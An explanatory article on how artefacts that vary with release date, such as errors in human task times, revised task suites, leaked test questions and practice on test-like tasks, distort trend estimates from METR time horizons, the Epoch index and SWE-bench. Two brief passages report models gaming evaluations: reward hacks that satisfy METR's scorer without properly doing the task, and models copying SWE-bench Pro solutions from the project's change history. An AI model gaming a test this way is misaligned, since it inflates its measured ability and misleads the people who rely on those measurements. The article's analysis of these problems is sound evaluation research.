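# How measurement artefacts that change with release date distort estimates of AI progress

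## How can a measurement error change the apparent speed of AI progress?

Researchers who want to know how fast artificial intelligence is improving usually start with each AI model's release date and its score on a *benchmark*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the release date is the day the developer made the model publicly available. Researchers plot the scores against the release dates and fit a line or curve through the points. The slope of this *capability trend* is their estimate of the speed of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) observe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that large investments and policy debates depend on that estimate.

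A model's score depends partly on its *capability*, meaning what it can do, and partly on how people made the test, ran it or analysed the results. An *artefact* is the part of the score that comes from the testing or analysis. Many artefacts don't distort the trend in scores, but those that change with release date can make progress look faster or slower than it is.

### The two trends in most common use

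A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complains that models learn to ace each new test almost at once, and that scores on the harder test that replaces it can't be compared with the old ones. A test is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them.

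In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by putting tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time that a skilled person needs. They worked at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Their 170 tasks came mostly from software engineering and machine learning. People took 3 seconds to pick the shell script out of four file names, 56 minutes to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and 8 hours to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies. For each model, the team fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time people needed, then found the task length at which that chance was 50%. That length is the model's *50% time horizon*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The horizon measures how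 hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR updates its estimates.

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizons of the best models lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up is a doubling. A straight line on such an axis means exponential growth, and its slope can be stated as a *doubling time*, the time it takes the best models' time horizon to double. Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons; METR uses the dates only to plot the finished estimates. The exponential growth is therefore a pattern in the data, not an assumption of the method. For the same reason, no step of the method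 corrects for an error that grows from one year's models to the next.

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). The index has no outside unit such as minutes. Instead, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the lack of an outside unit lets the index pool many more tests but makes its values harder to interpret. Progress on the ECI has followed straight lines, so its speed is measured in points per year. Using data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found a rate of 6 points a year for record-setting models without reasoning and 14 for record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer and first appeared in September 2024.

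### Capability, artefact and noise

For any one model,

observed score = capability + artefact + noise.

Noise is the chance variation that makes a model pass a few more or a few fewer tasks on another run or with a different sample of tasks, and it averages out over many repetitions. An artefact does not average out, because it affects every repetition. For time horizons, the three terms add up on the logarithmic scale, so an artefact that multiplies a horizon by 1.5 adds log₂ 1.5, or about 0.585 of a doubling.

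Errors in METR's testing can make a model's horizon too high or too low. Staff run each model six times on every task and then look for reward hacks, which are runs where the model satisfied the automatic scorer without properly doing the task. A hack they miss counts as a success and raises the horizon. They also check whether the model had enough tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A run that ends because the token budget ran out counts as a failure and lowers the horizon.

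The standard way to fit a straight line is ordinary least squares, which gives a slope of Cov(date, score) / Var(date). The covariance on top measures how far dates and scores rise together, and the variance underneath measures how widely the dates spread. Putting the three parts of the score into this expression gives

measured slope = true slope + Cov(date, artefact) / Var(date),

plus a term for noise that is zero on average. The bias in the slope therefore depends on how the artefact lines up with release date. Its average size does not enter.

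An artefact that is equal for all models doesn't covary with release date, so it moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found a similar result after reworking METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical variation between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A shift in level still affects predictions of when models will reach a given threshold. With a doubling time of seven months, a tenfold error in the level shifts that date by 23 months.

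Other artefacts differ from model to model but have no relation to release date, so they add scatter around the line. When METR (2026) moved its tests to new software, the estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5, the newest of the three, fell from 289 to 270. Much of this may be run-to-run noise. Scatter makes the slope less certain without systematically raising or lowering it, but with only a dozen or so models on the chart, the errors can correlate with release date by chance and shift the slope.

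A measurement artefact biases the slope when it rises or falls with release date. The link to date can be indirect. Old models fail at long tasks and new ones pass nearly all the short ones, so an error in the human times for short tasks mostly affects old models, and an error in those for long tasks mostly affects new ones. Kwa and colleagues found a likely example when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems with human time estimates. The doubling time was shorter there, and they suggest that the annotators may have underestimated the times for easier problems more than those for harder ones. That would shrink the older models' horizons and steepen the line. ErnestScribbler raises a similar worry that the people who attempted METR's harder tasks may have been more skilled, but could not test this without data that METR holds.

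Kwa and colleagues say that even if their absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead, in under a decade, to AI agents that can do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. This holds if the error is the same for all models. But if the error had grown steadily from nothing to a tenfold overestimate over the six years of their data, progress would have been slower than they measured. Six years at seven months per doubling is 10.3 doublings. The error would account for 3.3 of them, leaving 7.0 real doublings and a true doubling time of more than ten months.

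### A worked example

Suppose five models are released six months apart with true time horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, so the true doubling time is 6 months. Suppose also that an artefact inflates the newest model's measured horizon by a factor of 1.5, from 16 hours to 24.

If the inflation grows evenly over the 24 months, the oldest model has none and each later model has a little more than the one before. Capability contributes 4 doublings and the artefact adds 0.585. Dividing 24 months by 4.585 gives a measured doubling time of about 5.2 months. The points still lie on a straight line, so nothing in the chart would reveal the artefact.

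If the whole inflation arose in the last 6 months, the first four estimates are correct and the fifth is too high. The horizon then seems to triple between the fourth and fifth models. Tripling is about 1.585 doublings, so the doubling time over that stretch is 6 / 1.585, or about 3.8 months. The chart seems to show steady progress followed by a marked acceleration. A single line through all five models gives a doubling time of 5.4 months, so fitting only that line would miss most of the apparent acceleration.

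An artefact can also hide progress. Testers might give the newest model too small a token budget and measure 10.7 hours instead of the true 16. If the shortfall built up evenly, the measured doubling time is 7.0 months. If it arose in the last 6 months, the measured doubling time over that period is 14.5 months, and a reader could easily conclude that AI progress had stalled.

| Case | Measured horizons (hours) | Doubling time, one line through all five (months) | Doubling time, last 6 months only (months) |
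|---|---|---|---|
| No artefact | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Inflation spread over 24 months | 1, 2.2, 4.9, 10.8, 24 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Inflation in the last 6 months | 1, 2, 4, 8, 24 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Deflation spread over 24 months | 1, 1.8, 3.3, 5.9, 10.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Deflation in the last 6 months | 1, 2, 4, 8, 10.7 | 6.8 | 14.5 |

The last column is asymmetric because the doubling time is one divided by the slope. It shrinks slowly as the slope rises and grows without limit as the slope nears zero, so an error of a given size changes the doubling time more when it understates progress than when it overstates it.

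For an artefact that grows evenly over a stretch of *W* months and ends by multiplying the newest horizon by *k*, the general rule is

1 / measured doubling time = 1 / true doubling time + log₂(*k*) / *W*.

For a true doubling time of 6 months to appear as 3 months, *k* would have to be 16 over a 24-month period, but only 2 over a 6-month period. Measurement error therefore distorts claims about the last half-year more easily than long-run trends, which are fairly robust.

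A factor of two is small compared with the current uncertainty about the strongest models. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that for a leading model released two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration in those months was real or a statistical artefact. A wide interval reflects noise, but noise in the last point of a short series can tilt the trend line just as an artefact would. Since May 2026, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its staff do not doubt that progress is fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report rapid gains in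 capabilities relevant to AI research and add that these are getting harder to measure.

On the ECI, the effect of a steadily growing artefact on the trend is the number of points it adds divided by the number of years. The reasoning-model trend covers 21 months, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If an artefact grew over that time until it added 3 points to the newest score, it would account for 1.7 of the trend's 14 points a year. Those 3 points are about half the width of Epoch AI's 90% interval for that model. The error would be noticeable, but far too small to explain the difference from the older models' trend of 6 points a year.

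### A slope that moved with the test

METR's revision of its task suite in January 2026 produced a change about as large as the one in the example. METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and repaired or dropped tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to hack. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for the much newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Because estimates fell for the old models and rose for the new ones, the covariance between release date and correction is positive, and the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

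The formula roughly reproduces the rise in the measured slope from two models. The revision lowered the estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 by 35% and raised the estimate for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 by 55%. This widened the gap between them by 1.26 doublings over 29 months, or 0.044 doublings per month. The measured slope rose by 0.049, from 0.184 to 0.233 doublings per month.

METR thinks the new suite is better overall, but attributes the change in slope to new tasks that probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new doubling time also lies inside the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, so it is too early to call the older figure the artefact. The episode does show that a reasonable change of tasks can make the slope about a quarter steeper, with hardly any change in the models tested. Over the full period since 2019, the doubling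 time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR carried over its old estimates for the three oldest models instead of retesting them. The other reason is that the formula divides by the variance of the release dates, which is far larger when the dates span more than six years than when they span under three.

Release dates and the choice of models can also introduce errors. A developer may release a model months after finishing its training. If that delay shrank from six months to three over a two-year stretch, 27 months of development would fit into 24 months of release dates, and a doubling time of 6 months would appear to be 5.3 months. Missing models can make progress look slower, because a trend that lacks the strongest recent models ends too low. METR cautions that its list is not a complete record of the most capable systems, and in May 2026 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among those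 without an estimate.

### Why "confounding" is a loose word here

People often call artefacts that change with release date *confounders*. Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them move together even though neither affects the other. For example, hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and swimming, so ice-cream sales and drownings rise and fall together.

Release date stands in for whatever developers did differently over time, such as using more computing power, more data and better training methods. The date itself doesn't cause the differences between models. The trend line describes how later models differ from earlier ones, and an artefact makes that description inaccurate.

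Some artefacts share a cause with capability, which can fairly be called confounding. For example, a developer who collects more text from the web gets a more capable model and probably also more copies of leaked test questions. Saturation is different because the model's own capability causes the error. A test without hard tasks measures a strong model less accurately than a weak one. Poor estimates of how long humans take on long tasks are ordinary measurement error that happens to affect one generation of models more than another.

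This distinction affects whether an analyst can correct for an error by comparing similar models. If someone has recorded how much each model's training data overlaps with the test, an analyst can treat overlap as a *covariate*, a feature other than release date that may affect the score, and compare models with equal overlap. This doesn't work for saturation, because models equally close to the top of the test have about equal capability, so comparing only those models removes the progress along with the error. Using harder tasks is a more reliable solution. People discussing AI trends often use "confounding" loosely to mean only that some artefact varies with release date, whatever the reason.

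### The main kinds of artefact

In the entries below, *elicitation* means everything a tester does to get a model's best performance, including prompts, tools, computing budget and the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. Filtering against existing models, a common practice that Kwa and colleagues criticise, means building a benchmark from questions that the best current models get wrong, as the makers of HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam did. Those models then score low by design, so the next generation can appear to improve sharply.

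| Artefact | What changes with release date | Usual push on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination: test questions or answers in the training data | Later models have had more chances to absorb a public test | Steeper |
| Training on the test task: practice on similar material, without the test's own questions | Developers of newer models do more of it | Steeper, where it counts as an artefact at all |
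| Unequal elicitation | Newer models often get better tools and larger budgets | Steeper; flatter if the set-up does not suit the newest models |
| Filtering against existing models | Only the models of that time have artificially low scores | Steeper just after the test appears |
| Saturation | The newest models run out of hard tasks | Flatter for percentage scores; either way for time horizons |
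| Errors in human times | Long tasks, which decide the newest horizons, have the weakest data | Either way |
| Uneven scale | Equal steps on the scale can differ in difficulty, and models reach them at different dates | Either way |

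## How much do leaked test questions raise the scores of newer models?

A model can answer test questions partly from memory if the questions, their answers or close variants were in its training data. This *contamination* makes the estimated capability trend too steep if later models were trained on more of a test than earlier ones.

### Why later models have seen more of a test

A model cannot learn from a test that did not exist when its developer gathered the training data. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A model with a 2020 cutoff cannot have trained on a test published in 2021, but by the time of the next model, people have had a year or two to copy and discuss the test. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new tests quickly turn up in code repositories, forums and other datasets,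 which makes it difficult for developers to keep them out of training data.

Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, measured this spread for six multiple-choice tests. They searched the web for each question together with its correct answer, then checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for training language models. Between 2017–2020 and 2020–2023, the share of questions that had leaked rose by up to 21 percentage points for tests taken from academic exams. It rose by 8.3 points for HellaSwag, whose questions come from online how-to articles, and by only 0.2 points for Winogrande, whose questions were all written from scratch.

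In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an index that searches 46 terabytes of web text for exact wording. They counted a question as leaked if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared somewhere in the text. For some well-known tests, the table gives the share of questions that had leaked into each of two older text collections and two web crawls from early 2025.

| Test | Text up to 2020 (the Pile) | Text up to 2022 (DCLM-baseline) | Crawl of January 2025 | Next crawl, 2025 |
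|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 3.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| SWE-bench (software bugs) | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Leakage of the newer tests starts at zero, since nobody could have copied AIME 2024 in 2022, and then grows unevenly. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 10% is three problems, and the share of GSM8K found fell from 5.5% in one crawl to 0.8% in the next. Xu and colleagues point out that a single crawl is a smaller and less selective sample than DCLM-baseline, which draws on ten years of crawls. A developer who trains on many crawls collects the leaks from all of them, so a model's total exposure to an old test tends to grow even when the latest crawl is fairly clean.

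The leaks occurred because test makers had taken questions from the internet, other people had built quizzes from the test, and papers and blogs had quoted questions as examples.

### Copies, paraphrases and solutions

An exact copy of a test question most obviously distorts scores when it includes the answer. Of the matches Xu and colleagues found in the January 2025 crawl, 58% had the question and correct answer word for word, 6% had the answer reworded, and 30% had the question without its answer. Exact copies are the easiest leaks to remove, because a developer can delete any training document that shares a long string of text with a test.

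Paraphrases survive that filter. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other material that does too, including fragments of solutions, records of discussions and synthetic data (training text written by another model). In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such material in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish all its training data. They counted a training example as a *semantic duplicate* of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. A program picked out the passages closest in meaning to each question, and a language model judged which were true duplicates.

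They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, and for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python exercises. These figures are probably too low, because the search covered only 1% of the text from the first and largest stage of training. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic. The Olmo team has since removed those copies.

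Some of this is hard to call leakage. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and programmers often write that function without having heard of MBPP. In such cases there is no sharp line between contamination and practice on similar tasks, which may teach a model something useful.

A model may also have seen a leaked solution without ever seeing the question. When programmers fix a bug in an open-source project, the corrected code and the release notes stay online. If a test maker later turns the bug into a test task, a model may already know the fix. A search for the wording of the questions misses this kind of leak, so the 0.2% for SWE-bench in the table is weak evidence of how many of its answers models have seen.

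### What a leak is worth in points

Suppose that a share *c* of a test's questions has leaked, and that without the leak a model would have answered a proportion *a* of those questions correctly. The leak can help only with the rest, so

largest possible rise in score = *c* × (1 − *a*).

With 5.5% of GSM8K leaked, a model that would otherwise score 60% gains at most 2.2 points, and one that would score 95% gains at most 0.3. The stronger model gains less because a leak only helps on questions a model would otherwise get wrong, and it has fewer of those.

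Growing leakage can make progress look too fast between some models and too slow between others. Suppose three successive models have true scores of 30%, 60% and 90%, and the leaked share of the test rises from 0% to 10% to 20%. Leakage can add at most 0, 4 and 2 points, which would make the measured scores 30%, 64% and 92%. The measured gain is then 34 points between the first two models and 28 between the last two, although the true gain is 30 points each time.

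The limit fails if a leak also helps with questions that did not leak, and Spiesberger and colleagues showed that this can happen. They trained Olmo 3 and two Qwen models on 10,000 ordinary examples each. In a second run, they replaced 500 of the examples with reworded versions of 125 puzzles from MuSR, a reasoning test. They then tested both versions of each model on 125 other MuSR puzzles. The versions trained on the reworded puzzles scored 10 to 11 points higher, though part of Olmo's gap arose because the ordinary training made it worse at MuSR.

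The team chose four rewordings per puzzle to match the rate of duplicates they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo's real data. But because they reworded 125 puzzles at once, one in twenty training examples was a MuSR puzzle, which is a large share for a single test. The result is therefore better evidence that gains can spread to unseen questions than it is of their size in commercial models.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the effect of an even heavier leak. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire tests, and compared it with the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. The leak raised the average score from 42.5% to 53.3%, so the model still got nearly half the questions wrong after training on three copies of each. On AIME 2025 the score rose from 21.7% to 40%, while on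 AMC 2023, an easier mathematics competition, it stayed at 77.5%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average more than the leak did, to 61.2%.

To measure the effect of accidental rather than deliberate leaks, Li and colleagues compared models' accuracy on the leaked and unleaked questions of the same test. Models did up to 14% better on the leaked questions of C-Eval, a Chinese exam test, and up to 7% better on those of HellaSwag, but hardly any better on those of MMLU. The comparison is rough, because the questions that people copy may be easier or better known than the others. Larger models tended to gain more. On ARC, a test of school science, the advantage was 11% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 6% for the 7-billion-parameter version. If later models memorise better, the same leak raises their scores more, although their higher scores also leave less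 room for improvement.

In controlled experiments, a heavy leak raised scores by about ten points. If that gain built up evenly over two years, it would add five points a year to the trend on that test. We cannot tell from these experiments how much of this has happened in practice. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that leakage has grown, because training data have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020, but they did not compare models from different years.

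### New tests that old models could not have seen

The most direct way to look for an effect in real models is to give them a test that is certainly not in their training data. Li and Flanigan (2024) did this in *Task Contamination* for 12 models from 2020 to 2023, including five versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They used 16 datasets of simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairings and newer in the other 56. For each pairing, they checked whether the model did better than always giving the most common answer.

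Models beat the constant guess much more often on the older datasets. Li and Flanigan then looked only at the 51 newer pairings in which they could not get the model to produce examples of the task from memory. The model beat the constant guess by a statistically significant margin in only one of them. They also tested models on turning questions into database queries. Models that reproduced more of the dataset's own queries word for word scored higher, with a correlation of 0.88.

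They concluded that much of the improvement from the first GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 on such tasks was probably contamination. A comparison of two successive versions of GPT-3 supports this well, because performance rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones, which a general gain in capability would not explain. The correlation is weaker evidence, since a more capable model might both remember more and write better queries. The newer datasets don't seem to have been harder, since after the tasks known to be difficult were removed, smaller models trained specifically for each remaining task did equally well on old and new ones. However, the authors counted any examples of the task as contamination, even if the test questions themselves had never leaked.

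A year later, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reported quite different results for stronger models. The team, working for the data company Scale AI, rebuilt GSM8K, which OpenAI had published in 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and matched them to the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, people picked the new one 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes. Harder problems therefore don't explain why a model does worse on GSM1k.

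The largest drops in score on the new problems were about 8%. Microsoft's Phi models and most models from the French company Mistral scored lower on the new problems at nearly every size, while the leading models of the time, GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models whose scores dropped had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still solved over half of the new problems.

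Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the leading models' results: the developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic to solve the problems without the leak. They lean towards the second, because Mistral's largest model was the only one of its models whose score didn't drop, and a company is unlikely to clean the data for just one model. That explanation fits the formula above. It also limits what GSM1k can show about trends, because the best models already scored over 95% on GSM8K, so a leak could barely raise their scores.

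Leakage did not explain all of the drops either. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, and one of the most affected models showed little sign of having memorised the test. Its developers may have trained it on material resembling the test, or chosen among versions of the model by their GSM8K scores.

### SWE-bench Verified, where leaks met faulty tests

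By 2026 the clearest case of contamination at the frontier involved a programming test called SWE-bench Verified. It has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the description and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden checks. OpenAI released this version of SWE-bench in August 2024, after engineers screened out tasks with obvious faults, and most AI developers came to quote its scores. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop using the test.

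One reason was leakage. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they had memorised. Because GPT-5 could see the correct fix, another model checked that it had not revealed too much. Each of the three models tested reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a fix when given only the task's identification number.

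The other reason was faulty checks. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve reliably in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the hidden checks required details that a correct solution need not have, such as a specific function name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the checks covered work that the description had not asked for, and another 5.1% had other problems.

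These two faults distort the trend in opposite directions. The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole test. If models cannot pass these tasks without leaked information, they cannot score much above 84% without it, and progress will seem to stall as they near that level. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Leakage raises scores, most of all on the faulty tasks, because a model that remembers the original fix can supply details the task leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled which version of the software had introduced a feature the task didn't mention.

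Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task test, as much as the six months of progress, though that progress could still be real. OpenAI did not estimate how many points leakage had added, and nobody can say how much it steepened the trend without the same figures for earlier models. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, and leaks may also have helped on sound tasks. Besides errors in the human times, leaked fixes may be another reason why Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled faster on SWE-bench Verified than on their own tasks.

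OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder leaks. It withdrew the advice later that year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks leaves about 144 failures, while OpenAI's two reviews counted 200 and 249 broken tasks, so the top model must have passed at least 56 of them. Some broken tasks had checks so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass, but by OpenAI's counts these were too few to explain all the passes. On the other broken tasks it passed, the model either guessed or already knew what the checks required.

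Models can also find answers during the test itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied the solution from the project's change history. The answer was in the test environment, not the training data, so this is not strictly contamination. It inflates scores in the same way, but cleaner training data would not prevent it.

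### Comparing questions from before and after the cutoff

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to detect leaks from scores alone. A common method is to compare a model's accuracy on test questions from before its knowledge cutoff with its accuracy on questions from after it. Because the model cannot have trained on the later questions, researchers usually take clearly lower accuracy on them as a sign that the earlier ones had leaked. Several models showed this drop on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems.

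*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that leakage may not produce the expected drop in accuracy after a model's training cutoff. The team collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini used them to write questions that each needed several steps of reasoning, and 1,643 passed the quality checks. The team gave these questions to eight models with cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.19 points after the cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78), even though many of the older papers were probably in the models' training data.

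The team then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the summaries of the same papers, removing five important terms from each. With the same kind of papers and dates but a different form of question, accuracy now usually fell after the cutoff. It fell by only 0.7 to 2.3 points for the three models from the main experiment when a language model judged the answers. For three other models, tested on papers from an earlier study, it fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

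Rewording had the same effect elsewhere. When o4-mini reworded the LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked, the clear fall in GPT-4's and GPT-4o's scores disappeared. On questions about news events from Wikipedia, rewording shrank GPT-4o-mini's fall from 7.6 points to 5.0 and turned GPT-4's fall of 1.0 points into a rise of 2.8.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues studied OLMo 2, a model with public training data, using 40 papers known to be in that data. They used *influence functions*, which estimate which training documents most affected a given answer. The source paper was the most influential document in 77.5% of cases for fill-in-the-blank questions, but in only 17.5% for questions written by o4-mini. Questions that repeat a paper's wording apparently trigger the model's memory of it far more often than rewritten questions do.

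A test may therefore be contaminated even if scores do not fall. All 40 of those papers were in the training data, yet rewritten questions would not have revealed this. But if remembering a paper does not help a model answer a rewritten question, the leak may not raise the score much either. The before-and-after test detects only leaks that help the model, and its result holds only for the forms of question that someone has tried.

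The rise of 2.19 points also needs some care, because all eight models answered the same questions. If the later papers happened to yield easier questions, all eight models would score higher together, and the confidence interval would be too narrow because it treats each model as separate evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later papers may contain more trivial results. Likewise, a fall after the cutoff may only mean that the newer questions are harder.

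### METR's tasks with the public ones left out

METR can check for leaks another way because it keeps most of its tasks private. Of the 228 tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, 34 (about 15%) have public descriptions and solutions. In March 2026, METR recalculated every model's 50% time horizon using only the private tasks. If public tasks had leaked, the horizons of newer models should shrink.

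Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, in either direction. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. It also had the longest horizon at the time, so this is the pattern that a growing leak would produce.

METR nevertheless thinks a leak is not the cause. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five public machine-learning research tasks. On four of these, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of its attempts, compared with 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for Claude Opus 4.5, released a few months earlier. They are optimisation tasks, in which the model keeps improving something measurable, and Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such work in general, including on separate tasks that Anthropic had used. Anthropic also told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and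 METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

The general skill at optimisation is the most persuasive of these points. Outsiders cannot verify what Anthropic trained on, and a simple check for memorised text would miss paraphrases like those that got past Olmo's filters. The recalculation cannot settle the matter by itself, because excluding the public tasks also excludes all of RE-Bench, which removes both the effect of any leak and a real strength of the model. METR thinks a handful of tasks can shift the estimated horizon of a model this close to the limit of the test. Both estimates lie well inside METR's wide confidence interval for this model.

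METR's stricter measure, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, showed a fainter sign of leakage. It fell for most recent models on the private tasks alone, which could reflect either a slight leak or a different mix of tasks. Even if leakage explained the whole drop in Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, the newest point on that trend would be too high by only 0.74 of a doubling, or about three months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days, and the earlier points would hardly move.

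## Does practice on test-like tasks count as progress?

A developer can raise a model's test score by training it on material similar to the test, even if no test questions leak. This is called *training on the test task*. It breaks no rule, and developers often do it on purpose. Like a student working through past exam papers, the model can learn some of the subject and also how the questions tend to be asked. If newer models have had more of this practice than older ones, it accounts for part of the rise in scores. That part is an artefact to the extent that the practice taught models the style of the questions rather than the subject.

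*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much of the newer models' lead practice on test-like tasks could explain.

### Old and new models at equal computing power

The team tested 56 *base models*. A base model has been through pretraining, the stage in which it first learns to predict text, but not the later tuning that turns it into a chatbot. The models dated from 2021 to mid-2024 and had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The main tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems.

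The team divided the models at November 2023 because developers' reports began around then to mention practices that prepare a model for tests. Qwen's developers added instructions with example answers to the pretraining data. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their text to look more like questions and answers. Google and Meta chose the mix of training text for Gemma and Llama 3 by trying different mixes and comparing the benchmark scores.

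Newer models might also do better simply because developers spent more computing power on them. To rule this out, the team compared models at equal training compute, which they estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens of training text. Llama 2 70B, with 2 trillion tokens, comes to 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters but 15 trillion tokens, which makes 7.2 × 10²³, so the two count as near equals. The team then fitted

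accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + noise.

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is training compute, *c* is the point below which models only guess, and *α* is the gain from more compute. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same compute. This lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The average training dates of the two groups are about 11 months apart, so scores at equal compute seem to rise by roughly 8 points a year on MMLU and 21 on GSM8K.

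### Giving every model the same practice

The team could not find out how much practice each model had already had, so they gave every model a large amount of the same extra practice before testing it. If practice has diminishing returns and the amount is large enough, all the models end up about equally prepared.

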